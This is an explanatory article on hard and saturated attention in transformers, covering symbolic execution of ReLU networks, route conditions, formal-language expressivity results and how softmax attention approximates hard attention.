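# Hard and saturated attention: can a transformer's attention be read as program branches?

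## Attention, program branches and the hard-attention idealisation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Hard attention and saturated attention are simplified versions of attention in which all the weight goes to the position or positions with the highest score.

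Theorists adopted these versions because ordinary attention is hard to reason about, but the versions could also have a practical use. Under hard or saturated attention, a transformer's computation splits into separate cases, like the branches of a program, which engineers could in principle analyse with software-checking tools. Whether trained language models are close enough to the simplified versions for this to work is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "close enough" means.

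### One attention head

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors that enter a layer. An attention head has three matrices, Q, K and V, whose entries come from training. Multiplying by them gives each position a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. The names suggest a lookup: the head compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions and returns a blend of the values. In the standard definition, as set out by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, the steps for position i are these:

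1. Compute an attention score for every position j: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors.
2. Apply the causal mask. In models that generate text from left to right, every position after i gets a score of minus infinity, so that no information flows backwards from later text.
3. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax: wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). The weights add up to 1, and every unmasked position gets a positive one.
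4. Output the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, multiplies each output by another matrix and adds the results to xᵢ. The feed-forward network then applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), a simple non-linear function and a second affine map, and the layer adds that result too. Most transformers also include layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales with learned constants.

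### A ReLU pattern as a program path

The feed-forward part already splits into branches. In the usual theoretical definition, its non-linear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) rewrote it as an if-statement that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. One run of the network then corresponds to one path through a program, described by which neurons were on and which were off.

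Symbolic execution analyses software along such paths. The tool runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. At each if-statement it explores both branches and adds each branch's condition to a list for that path, called the path condition. Each path ends with a formula for the output and the constraints under which it applies. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) works through a tiny network for the exclusive-or function, whose first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. On the path for the input (1, 0), the first neuron is on, which gives the condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The second neuron is off, which gives the equivalent condition x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0. Everywhere in that half of the plane, the hidden layer equals (x₁ − x₂, 0) and the output is a linear function of the input.

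The same is true of a ReLU network of any size. Once every neuron's state is fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. The inputs that share a pattern of states form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) explains. A question about one highly non-linear network therefore becomes a series of questions about finitely many affine functions, which is the main idea of *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application to Understanding* (2019).

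In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) translates each ReLU neuron with pre-activation z into two cases, one where z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, and one where z > 0 and the output is z. This turns any ReLU network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, and an algorithm exists that decides every such formula. However, a network with M neurons has up to 2ᴹ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and even deciding whether some input in a given range can produce an output in another is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

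Gopinath and colleagues avoided the explosion by following only the path of one chosen input. They took a small network trained on handwritten digits and an image it labelled 3, and wrote the output as a linear expression in the image's 784 pixels. They then searched for a one-pixel change that would alter the label without changing any neuron's state, and found that turning one pixel black changed the label from 3 to 8. Fixing the path therefore makes the output easy to calculate, but the output and even the label can still change.

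### Unique-hard and saturated attention

Attention has no if-statement, but the idealised forms create one by replacing the softmax in step 3. Unique-hard attention gives weight 1 to a single top-scoring position and 0 to all others, and a fixed convention decides whether the leftmost or rightmost position wins a tie. Saturated attention shares the weight equally among all positions tied for the top score. For Bollig's example scores (3, 7, 4, 7), leftmost unique-hard attention gives the weights (0, 1, 0, 0) and saturated attention gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5).

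Strobl and colleagues note that some authors use "hard attention" for one of the two forms and some for the other; they call saturated attention "average-hard attention". The two forms also overlap. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) notes that saturated attention reduces to hard attention when a single position has the highest score, and becomes a uniform average when all positions tie.

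Take a row of three scores, (2, 2, 0). Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the softmax weights are 7.39/15.78, 7.39/15.78 and 1/15.78. Scaling the scores up, or breaking the tie slightly, has these effects:

| Scores | Softmax weights | Saturated weights | Leftmost unique-hard weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (10, 10, 0), five times larger | 0.49999, 0.49999, 0.00002 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
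| (2.1, 2, 0) | 0.49, 0.45, 0.06 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (10.5, 10, 0), five times larger | 0.62, 0.38, 0.00002 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (105, 100, 0), fifty times larger | 0.993, 0.007, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Multiplying the scores (2, 2, 0) by 5 leaves almost no weight on the third position and equal weight on the first two, and no larger factor will separate those two. Softmax attention therefore approaches saturated attention as the scale grows. Unique-hard attention also needs a tie-breaking rule, which softmax does not provide. Merrill and colleagues point to an earlier derivation of saturated attention as the limit of a network whose weights grow very large, which is one reason to expect saturated attention to resemble what training produces.

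How quickly the softmax weights approach the limit depends on the gap, the difference between the top score and the next lower score in the row. In (2, 2, 0) the gap is 2. Raising the first score by 0.1 cuts the gap to 0.1, and the saturated weights jump from an even split between the first two positions to all the weight on the first, while the softmax weights hardly change. Saturated attention is discontinuous wherever the top scores tie. Scores in a trained network come from long floating-point calculations, so they seldom tie exactly unless something forces them to, as in a head whose scores are all zero. Researchers who call a trained head saturated nearly always mean that it is saturated to within some tolerance.

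### What a fixed route buys

The route of an input is the record of which position or tied set every head selects at every query position. It does for attention what the on/off pattern does for ReLUs. Suppose that on some route a head at position i spreads its weight over the set T. Its output is then

(1/|T|) Σⱼ∈T Vxⱼ.

With the exponentials gone, each head computes an average over known positions with known coefficients, which is linear in the incoming vectors. Adding up the heads and adding xᵢ back in keeps it linear. If the ReLU pattern is also fixed, the feed-forward network is affine, and so is the whole layer if we leave out layer normalisation. A composition of affine layers is affine, so the network's final scores for the next token are an affine function of the input embeddings.

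The conditions that select the route are less tidy. For the query at position i, position j outscores position m when

xᵢᵀ QᵀK (xⱼ − xₘ) > 0.

The inequality is quadratic because the input enters through both the query and the keys. Depth does not raise the degree, because on a fixed route the vectors entering a later layer are still affine in the original embeddings, and the product of two affine expressions is quadratic. ReLU conditions stay linear because they also apply to affine expressions. A tie inside T adds quadratic equations instead of inequalities.

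Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, make the same distinction. If the keys stay constant and only the query varies, the inequalities are linear and the regions are convex polyhedra, as in ReLU networks. In full self-attention, where the keys and the query both depend on the input, they describe the inequalities as "generally quadratic".

A two-position example shows the difference. Suppose the score is a plain dot product, position 1 has the constant embedding (0, 0, 5), and position 2 has the embedding (a, b, 1). The query at position 2 scores 5 against position 1 and a² + b² + 1 against itself, so hard attention selects position 1 when a² + b² < 4. This condition describes the inside of a circle, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly. The region for the other branch, outside the circle, is not even convex. Tools that expect flat-sided regions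 cannot handle such a condition directly. The problem is still decidable, because Tarski proved that arithmetic over the real numbers with multiplication is decidable. However, Bollig cites a later procedure that runs in doubly exponential time, so decidability helps only in principle.

Leaving out layer normalisation is a larger concession than it may look. Su and Liu exclude it because it divides by a square root that depends on the input, which breaks the affine property. Normalisation would be affine if the mean and standard deviation were constants, but in a working language model they vary with every token. With normalisation, the routes still sort inputs of a given length into an enormous but finite number of cases, but the function within each case contains roots and quotients and is no longer affine.

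### Why softmax gives no finite set of cases

Ordinary attention also has a top-scoring position, so one could group inputs by which position scores highest without changing the model. However, a program branch that isn't taken contributes nothing to the result, while softmax gives every unmasked position a positive weight, so the values at lower-scoring positions stay in the sum.

Two positions are enough to show it. Let the keys k₁, k₂ and the values v₁, v₂ be constant numbers and let the query q vary. With the scaling factor left out, the head's output is

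v₂ + (v₁ − v₂) · σ((k₁ − k₂)q), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is an S-shaped curve. Unless the two keys or the two values coincide, its curvature is zero only at q = 0, so it is not a straight line on any interval, and no finite list of affine pieces can reproduce it. Su and Liu state more generally that softmax attention is "generally non-affine on every open set".

The logical guarantee weakens at the same point. Bollig presents a proof that verifying networks with sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to deciding the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation. This is Tarski's exponential function problem, which Bollig's 2026 notes list as unresolved. The equivalence does not cover attention, but expressing softmax attention on inputs of a fixed length requires exponentials, so the decision procedure for ReLU networks does not carry over to it.

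Lin and Barcelo (2025) say in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that theorists turned to hard attention because of the exponential function, and describe both forms of hard attention as approximations of practical transformers. A theorem about a hard-attention transformer therefore applies to a trained model only as far as the approximation holds, and it can hold in more than one way.

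### Concentration, hardening fidelity and route stability

Concentration is how few positions hold most of a head's weight on a given input, and it depends only on the weights. A common measure is entropy, which is 0 bits when one position has all the weight and log₂ n bits when n positions share it evenly. Lower entropy does not mean that a head is more saturated. A head that averages evenly over 64 tied positions has an entropy of 6 bits and is exactly saturated. A head with weights 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of only 0.47 bits but is less saturated, because its saturated weights would be (1, 0). Measuring saturation requires comparing the weights with the saturated weights for the same scores, and deciding how close scores must be to count as tied.

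Hardening fidelity measures how little the model's output changes when hard or saturated attention replaces its softmax attention. It depends on the values as much as the weights. Suppose the head with weights 0.9 and 0.1 has the values 0 and 100. Its softmax output is 10 and its hardened output is 0. If both values were the same, hardening would change nothing, however diffuse the weights. Su and Liu's bound on the error shrinks exponentially with the gap but grows with the distance between the top-scoring position's value and the others. Saturated attention can change the weights sharply when scores are nearly tied. With one score of 0.01 and 63 scores of 0, softmax produces almost an even average and gives the top position a weight of about 0.016, while saturated attention gives that position all the weight. Errors also propagate, because a small change in an early layer can alter which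 position scores highest in a later one. The hardened model then selects a different position from the one the original weights most heavily.

Neither property determines whether the route stays the same over a set of inputs, as it must if attention is to be read as a branch. For given queries and keys, the softmax never reorders the scores, so, as Su and Liu prove, the top-scoring position is the same at every scale. The route can be recorded from a softmax transformer without modifying it. That route can be stable even when the weights are diffuse. For example, a head that always gives its two positions scores of 2 and 1.9 never changes its top position, though the weights are roughly 0.52 and 0.48. The route can also change between inputs when the weights are concentrated. In the circle example with b = 0 and all scores multiplied by 1,000, one position holds practically all the weight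 at a = 1.99, and a different position does at a = 2.01.

Measurements on sampled texts can show how concentrated the attention weights were on those texts, and running a hardened copy on the same texts can show how far its outputs drifted. Treating a route as a program branch requires an argument that covers every input in a region, including unsampled ones. For attention, that means reasoning about the quadratic conditions on the region's boundary.

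## What transformers with hard or saturated attention can compute

Theorists have used hard and saturated attention mainly to find out which tasks a transformer can perform. Some of their results give an explicit program for every transformer of a certain kind, so they bear directly on whether attention can be read as branches. The results also depend on details such as how ties are broken, so it matters which idealisation a trained model is supposed to resemble.

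### Formal languages, circuits and temporal logic

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. It defines the yes/no task of deciding whether a given string belongs to the set. The parity language contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, so 1010 belongs to it and 1011 does not. The majority language contains the strings with more 1s than 0s. The Dyck languages contain the strings of correctly balanced brackets.

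To give a transformer such a task, theorists compute one number from the final vector at a designated position, usually the last, and count a positive number as a yes. The transformer recognises the language if one fixed set of weights gives the correct answer on every string of every length. This requirement rules out memorisation. If the length were bounded, a large enough model could solve the task with a lookup table, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

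Many of the results compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the languages that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can recognise. Each input length has its own circuit, a gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length. One example is the set of strings with two 1s in a row. A separate AND gate checks each neighbouring pair, and a single OR gate combines their outputs, so the depth is 2 at any length. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity and majority are outside AC⁰.

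The larger class TC⁰ adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. One such gate decides majority. These circuits are a natural comparison for transformers because they have constant depth, and a transformer's number of layers does not grow with the length of the text.

The star-free languages are a smaller class within the regular languages, which a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading a string once from left to right. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator, which means unlimited repetition. The language (ab)*, which contains ab, abab and so on, is star-free even though it is usually written with a star, because it consists of the strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The language (aa)*, the strings of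 a's of even length, is regular but not star-free, because recognising it requires counting modulo 2.

Linear temporal logic describes the same class with formulas that are true or false at each position of a string. Q_a is true where the string has an a. "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ is true at some earlier position and φ is true at every position in between. So "Q_b since Q_#" is true wherever only b's separate the current position from an earlier #.

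### The limits of selecting one position

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with unique-hard attention recognises parity or the Dyck languages. The proof relies on such a head reading only one position. For example, a head might give every 1 a score of 1 and every 0 a score of 0, with ties going to the left. If the string starts with a 1, the head selects the first position for every query, so fixing that symbol makes the head's output independent of all the others.

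Hahn showed that a version of this trick works on any unique-hard transformer. For long enough strings, one can leave 90 per cent of the symbols free, or any other fraction below 1, and fix the rest so that the output depends on at most c of the free symbols, where c does not grow with the length. The proof goes layer by layer. It starts by fixing symbols that give heads in the first layer their highest possible scores. Hahn uses a probabilistic argument to show that fixing a small share of the symbols is enough to limit each head to a bounded number of possible positions. Each first-layer vector then depends on a bounded number of symbols, so one can fold that layer into the input and repeat the argument on the next.

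The result for parity follows directly because, in a long string, some free symbol has no influence on the output, yet flipping it changes the correct answer. For brackets, Hahn first fills the start of the string with opening brackets and the end with closing ones, so that the middle can still determine whether the string is balanced.

The argument assumes very little about the rest of the network. The scoring functions and feed-forward steps can be arbitrary, and so can the position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each token stands. Only the numbers of layers and heads must stay fixed. It does not apply to languages in which a few symbols can settle the answer. To recognise strings made up entirely of 1s, for example, a head only has to select a 0 if there is one. (For softmax attention, Hahn proved a weaker limit, on how much a single symbol can influence the output.)

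*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) extended these limits by proving that every language a unique-hard transformer recognises is in AC⁰. The proof bounds the number of bits needed to represent each vector. An input vector needs to record only a symbol, its position and the length n of the string. A unique-hard head copies one vector, so after one layer with H heads each vector combines at most H + 1 such records, and after k layers at most (H + 1)ᵏ. For fixed H and k, the number of bits therefore grows only with log n. For a string of 1,000 symbols over a three-letter alphabet, one record takes 23 bits, and a two-layer model with one head per layer needs at most 92 bits per vector.

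Any function of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so its complete table fits into a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3. The circuit uses such tables to compute all attention scores, then compares every pair of scores, finds the leftmost position with the top score and copies that position's vector. Each layer adds constant depth and the number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is constant.

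AC⁰ includes some tasks that look demanding, such as recognising palindromes. Hao and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that does this. In the first layer, the head at each position selects the mirror-image position, and the feed-forward step records whether the two symbols differ. In the second layer, the head selects the leftmost position with a recorded mismatch, or the end marker if there is none. On the string abcca, positions 2 and 4 record a mismatch, so the second-layer head at the end marker selects position 2 and the transformer rejects the string. This head's selection works like a program branch, because the transformer accepts the string exactly when the head selects the end marker.

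### B-RASP and the star-free languages

AC⁰ is only an upper bound. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives an exact answer under narrower assumptions. It covers transformers with unique-hard attention, no position embeddings and strict masking, which lets a position attend to positions on one side of it but not to itself.

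Their proof goes through B-RASP, a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations imitate attention. All data in B-RASP are rows of true/false values, with one value for each position. A program starts with a row Q_σ for each symbol σ, which is true where the string has that symbol. Each line then computes a new row. A position-wise line combines earlier rows with AND, OR and NOT. An attention line has the form

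P(i) := ▶ⱼ [M(i, j), S(i, j)] V(i, j) : D(i).

The mask M determines which positions j are available, for example those with j < i. The condition S replaces the attention score. The line finds the rightmost available position j at which S is true and returns the value V(i, j). If there is no such position, it returns the default D(i). Replacing ▶ with ◀ selects the leftmost such position. The program accepts a string if a designated row Y is true at the last position.

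Consider strings over the symbols a, b and # that end with a #, then any number of b's, then another #. The temporal-logic formula for this language is

Q_# ∧ (Q_b since Q_#),

where ∧ means "and". Yang and colleagues' rule for translating "since", slightly simplified for this case, gives a program of two lines, in which ¬ means "not":

P(i) := ▶ⱼ [j < i, ¬Q_b(j)] Q_#(j) : 0

Y(i) := Q_#(i) ∧ P(i)

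The attention line finds the nearest earlier symbol that is not a b and returns 1 if that symbol is a #. On the string a#bb#, the program runs as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | # | b | b | # |
| Q_b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q_# | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Position that P selects | none | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

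Y is 1 at the last position, so the program accepts. The row of selected positions shows the route the program took on this string. On a#ba#, position 5 would select the a at position 4, P would be 0 there, and the program would reject.

Every B-RASP program compiles into a masked unique-hard transformer, with attention layers for the attention lines and feed-forward networks for the position-wise lines. The reverse translation works because each head copies a single vector. Without position embeddings, an input vector depends only on its symbol, so there are finitely many input vectors. Each head then combines the vector at the current position with one copied vector, so the number of possible results stays finite however long the string is. For an alphabet of m symbols and one head per layer, Yang and colleagues bound the number of vectors after k layers by (m + 1)^(2ᵏ) − 1. With two symbols,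 that is 8 after one layer, 80 after two and 6,560 after three. A fixed number of true/false rows can encode all these vectors and the scores between them, so a B-RASP program can reproduce the transformer bit by bit.

Reading attention as program branches is correct for this kind of transformer, because every such model has an equivalent B-RASP program and an equivalent formula. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the program is readable. The bound on the number of vectors grows doubly exponentially with depth. The translation into logic also requires conditions S that depend only on j, and rewriting a program in that form can make it exponentially larger.

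### Averaging and the majority language

Saturated attention can go beyond AC⁰ because it can average over many positions, and so can count. Merrill and colleagues use one layer with one head to recognise majority, the language of strings with more 1s than 0s. The head gives every position the same score and so returns the average of all the input vectors. If a 0 has the vector (1, 0) and a 1 has the vector (0, 1), the average for 10110 is (0.4, 0.6), the fractions of 0s and 1s. The rest of the network only has to compare the two numbers. An ordinary softmax head can do the same, because query and key matrices full of zeros produce equal scores. The language C-RASP, a later relative of B-RASP, is built around this kind of counting.

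Saturated attention can also do whatever unique-hard attention can, provided position embeddings are available to break ties. Hao and colleagues show this by subtracting j/N from the score of each position j, which gives the leftmost of the tied positions the highest score. For strings of a given length, N must be large enough that the subtraction doesn't change the order of scores that were not tied.

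Merrill and colleagues also proved an upper bound: the languages that saturated transformers recognise are in TC⁰ if the model uses floating-point numbers. Their proof bounds the size of the average that a head computes. If n floating-point numbers each have a number of bits proportional to log n, so does their sum, and the next layer can again use lookup tables. Threshold circuits of constant depth can carry out the addition and division inside the head. Hao and colleagues' method of recording which vectors a head has copied does not work here, because a head may average any subset of the n positions, and recording that subset could take n bits.

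### Tie-breaking, masks and position embeddings

The B-RASP example depended on breaking ties to the right. At position 5 of a#bb#, both the a at position 1 and the # at position 2 satisfied the condition, and the program had to select the nearer one, the #. If it had broken ties to the left, it would have selected the a and rejected a string in the language.

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, proved that this is a real loss of power and that no cleverer program can make up for it. They considered transformers in which every head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the left. Rightmost attention can imitate leftmost attention in two steps, by marking every position that has a match before it and then selecting the match without a mark. Leftmost attention cannot imitate rightmost attention. It cannot even read the preceding symbol. For position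 2, the head would have to select position 1, so position 1 would have to satisfy the condition. But then it would remain the leftmost match for position 3 and every later one. (The argument assumes a condition that depends only on j, which is enough for any B-RASP program.)

These leftmost transformers recognise exactly the languages that temporal logic can define with "at some earlier position" as its only temporal operator. Equivalently, these are the languages recognised by finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left. Such a machine can check whether an a has occurred, because the answer changes at most once, from no to yes. It cannot recognise (ab)*, which requires switching back and forth between expecting an a and expecting a b. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this limitation explains why transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, in which the model must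 recall the symbol that followed the most recent "write" instruction.

Strict masking, which prevents a position from attending to itself, also affects what a transformer can compute. The causal mask in ordinary language models allows a position to attend to itself. Yang and colleagues show that unique-hard transformers with this mask and no position embeddings cannot distinguish one symbol from several consecutive copies of it. These transformers can recognise strings of alternating blocks, such as aabbbab, but not (ab)*, where each block must have length 1.

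Position embeddings let these transformers recognise more languages. If the embeddings are sine waves with rational frequencies, they take only finitely many values, and strictly masked unique-hard transformers recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰. That class includes (aa)*, because the embeddings can mark every second position, but it does not include parity. If every position has its own embedding, as in the palindrome construction, the model can also recognise non-regular languages.

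Leftmost attention is more powerful with embeddings of that kind. Strobl and colleagues describe a result by Barceló and others that, given suitable position embeddings, leftmost-hard transformers can recognise every language definable in first-order logic with arbitrary yes/no properties of single positions, which includes all the star-free languages. Since most language models encode positions in some way, the limitation that Jerad and colleagues prove for leftmost attention may not apply to them.

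Deeper transformers can also recognise more languages. For every k, Yang and colleagues give a language that masked rightmost-hard transformers can recognise with k + 1 layers but not with k. This language consists of the strings that contain k + 1 a's in a row once all the c's are deleted.

### Numerical precision and softmax attention

The results on saturated attention depend heavily on how the model stores numbers. Merrill and colleagues' upper bound assumes floating-point numbers, which it treats as fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. If the model can use any fraction, one layer of saturated attention is enough to recognise every formal language. Each position i contributes 1/pᵢ if it has a 1, where pᵢ is the i-th prime number, and 0 otherwise. For the string 101, the contributions are 1/2 and 1/5, which add up to 7/10. The prime factors of the denominator are 2 and 5, so the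 1s are at positions 1 and 3. The theorem allows the next step to be almost any function, so that step can recover the whole string from this one number and decide whether it is in the language. Merrill and colleagues present this as a reason to restrict the number format, not as a description of real transformers.

Even their floating-point numbers need more bits as strings get longer, whereas real hardware uses a fixed number. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) proved that softmax-attention transformers with fixed precision, strict masking and no position embeddings recognise exactly the languages definable with "at some earlier position" as the only temporal operator, the same class as for leftmost-hard attention.

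The proof depends on rounding. At fixed precision, softmax weights that are too small round to zero. Because the weights add up to about 1, only a bounded number of positions can have nonzero weights, however long the string. The weighted sum in each head therefore has a bounded number of terms, and a logical formula can describe it.

Rounding also makes it surprisingly hard for a transformer to check whether a condition was true at some earlier position. The obvious method is a head that spreads its weight evenly over all earlier positions where the condition was true. With too many such positions, every weight rounds to zero and the head wrongly reports that there were none. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second layer. In their example, a head can cover only one position before its weights vanish:

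| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition is true here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer: true at an earlier position? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark: both rows above are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer: mark at an earlier position? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer reports 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer is wrong at positions 4 and 5, where two earlier positions satisfy the condition. It stops making marks once it reaches the number a head can cover, so the second layer can find the marks reliably. Together, the two layers give the right answer at every position.

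Li and Cotterell show that saturated attention has the same power as softmax attention under these assumptions. This does not contradict the majority construction, which needs numbers whose precision grows with the length of the string. Altabaa and colleagues make the same point about softmax attention: proofs that place it in TC⁰ usually assume such growth, and finite precision would confine it to AC⁰. The main results and their assumptions compare as follows:

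| Attention | Main assumptions | Languages recognised | Example out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard | Any position embeddings | Only languages in AC⁰ (Hao and colleagues) | Majority |
| Unique-hard, ties to the right | Strict mask, no position embeddings | Exactly the star-free languages (Yang and colleagues) | (aa)* |
| Unique-hard, ties to the left | Strict mask, no position embeddings | Exactly those definable with "earlier" alone (Jerad and colleagues) | (ab)* |
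| Softmax or saturated | Strict mask, no position embeddings, fixed precision | Exactly those definable with "earlier" alone (Li and Cotterell) | (ab)* |
| Saturated | Floating-point numbers that grow with log n | Only languages in TC⁰, including majority (Merrill and colleagues) | No regular language is known to be |

Softmax and leftmost-hard attention have equal power at fixed precision, so Jerad and colleagues recommend leftmost-hard attention as a simplified model of softmax transformers. Equal power here means that the two kinds of transformer can recognise the same languages, but their attention patterns may differ. The proof turns a softmax transformer into a formula, then turns the formula into a new leftmost-hard transformer whose layers and heads may be entirely different from the original's. A softmax transformer could spread its attention widely in every head and still have a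 leftmost-hard equivalent. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect that hardening a particular model's heads would preserve its output.

### What the theorems say about trained models

A proof that transformers can recognise a language usually describes weights that recognise it, but it does not show that training would find those weights. Parity is the standard example. Yang and colleagues note that other researchers have constructed softmax transformers that compute parity, but that transformers do not learn it in practice.

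A proof that transformers cannot recognise a language covers every setting of the weights, including those that training finds, but it applies only to models that satisfy its assumptions. Transformers with unique-hard attention cannot compute majority, yet Altabaa and colleagues trained small softmax transformers that learned it and generalised to longer strings than those in training. An impossibility proof also guarantees only that a model fails on some string, which may be longer than any text the model will process.

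A trained model can fail where a theorem says it must, but for a different reason than the one in the proof. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on languages inside and outside their class, and the models reached perfect accuracy on longer strings only for the languages inside it. The test strings had at most 500 symbols, too few for any weights to round to zero, so the limit on attention span that the proof relies on cannot have caused those failures.

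## When softmax attention reproduces hard attention

To approximate saturated attention, softmax attention needs a larger gap between the highest score and the rest as the text gets longer, because every additional position takes a little weight from the highest-scoring one.

### The weight on the top position

Suppose one position out of n has the top score and all the others trail it by exactly g. Dividing every term of the softmax by the exponential of the top score leaves 1 for the top position and e⁻ᵍ for each of the other n − 1. The top position's weight is therefore

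1 / (1 + (n − 1)e⁻ᵍ).

For a given gap this is the worst case, since a position that trails by more than g takes less weight.

| Positions | Weight at g = 5 | Weight at g = 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.54 | 0.994 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.957 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.022 | 18.4 |

A head with a gap of 10 is almost perfectly hard over a paragraph, but over a book-length text it can put more than 80 per cent of its weight on other positions. The gap required to keep attention equally hard grows only logarithmically with length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

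Heads that average over many positions are much less affected. If k positions tie for the top score, the weight on the other positions is proportional to (n − k)/k instead of n − 1. When half of all positions tie, a gap of 5 keeps 99.3 per cent of the weight on the tied positions at any length.

Leaked weight does harm only through the values it brings in. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, show this with the language of binary strings that start with 1. Their attention head scores the first symbol c higher than every other symbol. In one version, all other positions have a value of zero, so leakage weakens the output but never changes its sign. In another, every 1 contributes +½ and every 0 contributes −½. For the string 1000…0 of length n, the output is then positive only if the first symbol gets more than half the weight, which requires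 c > ln(n − 1). With c = 5, the model classifies this string correctly at n = 128 but not at n = 1,000.

Chiang and Cholak suspect that trained models resemble the second version, because training rarely makes a value exactly zero. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. None of the models was perfect, and those trained on strings of 10 symbols did barely better than chance.

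### How little one token can change

Hahn proved more generally that changing one input symbol, other than the last, changes the final vector at the last position by at most C/n, where C depends on the model's parameters but not on the input length n. The proof first bounds the size of the attention scores by a constant A, so no weight can exceed e²ᴬ/(n − 1). The vector at the changed position may change a lot, but that change affects the other positions only through attention, with a weight of order 1/n. Further layers increase C but leave the factor of 1/n unchanged.

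A softmax transformer can give the right answer even when changing one symbol barely moves its output. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity correctly at every input length n. For even n, its output is 2 tanh(c)/n² when the number of 1s is odd and the negative of that when it is even, where c is any positive constant. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004. That is enough for a yes/no decision at the end, but a later layer that needs a clear 0 or 1 could not use it. In a saturated transformer, by contrast, changing one symbol can move the output by an amount that does not shrink with length.

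The team behind B-RASP took up this problem with Lena Strobl. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, list four assumptions behind Hahn's lemma, each of which offers a way around it:

1. The model applies the softmax to unscaled scores. Temperature scaling drops this assumption by dividing the scores by a temperature τ that falls as n grows, which multiplies every gap by 1/τ.
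2. The number and values of the parameters do not depend on n. Rounding drops this one, because a feed-forward network that snaps activations to an ever finer grid has to grow.
3. The operations at each position are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that they magnify differences by at most a fixed factor. Layer normalisation in its original form is not, because it divides by a standard deviation that can be arbitrarily small.
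4. The position embeddings stay bounded. If they include the number n itself, the query matrix can multiply the scores by n, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

The third escape works in theory but not in practice. Chiang and Cholak use layer normalisation to turn an arbitrarily weak signal into one of fixed size, but every implementation they know of adds a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. With a typical constant of 0.00001, normalisation can magnify a signal by at most about 316, so Hahn's lemma applies again. In their tests, the performance of the parity model with such a constant still drifted towards chance as strings got longer.

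### Imitating unique-hard attention

Softmax attention can perform some operations without any adjustment to its temperature. In *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of hand-built transformer components, uniform averaging works under both softmax and saturated attention. The recipe for reading the preceding position, however, requires one of the two hard forms, because many positions may tie and the head has to pick the nearest.

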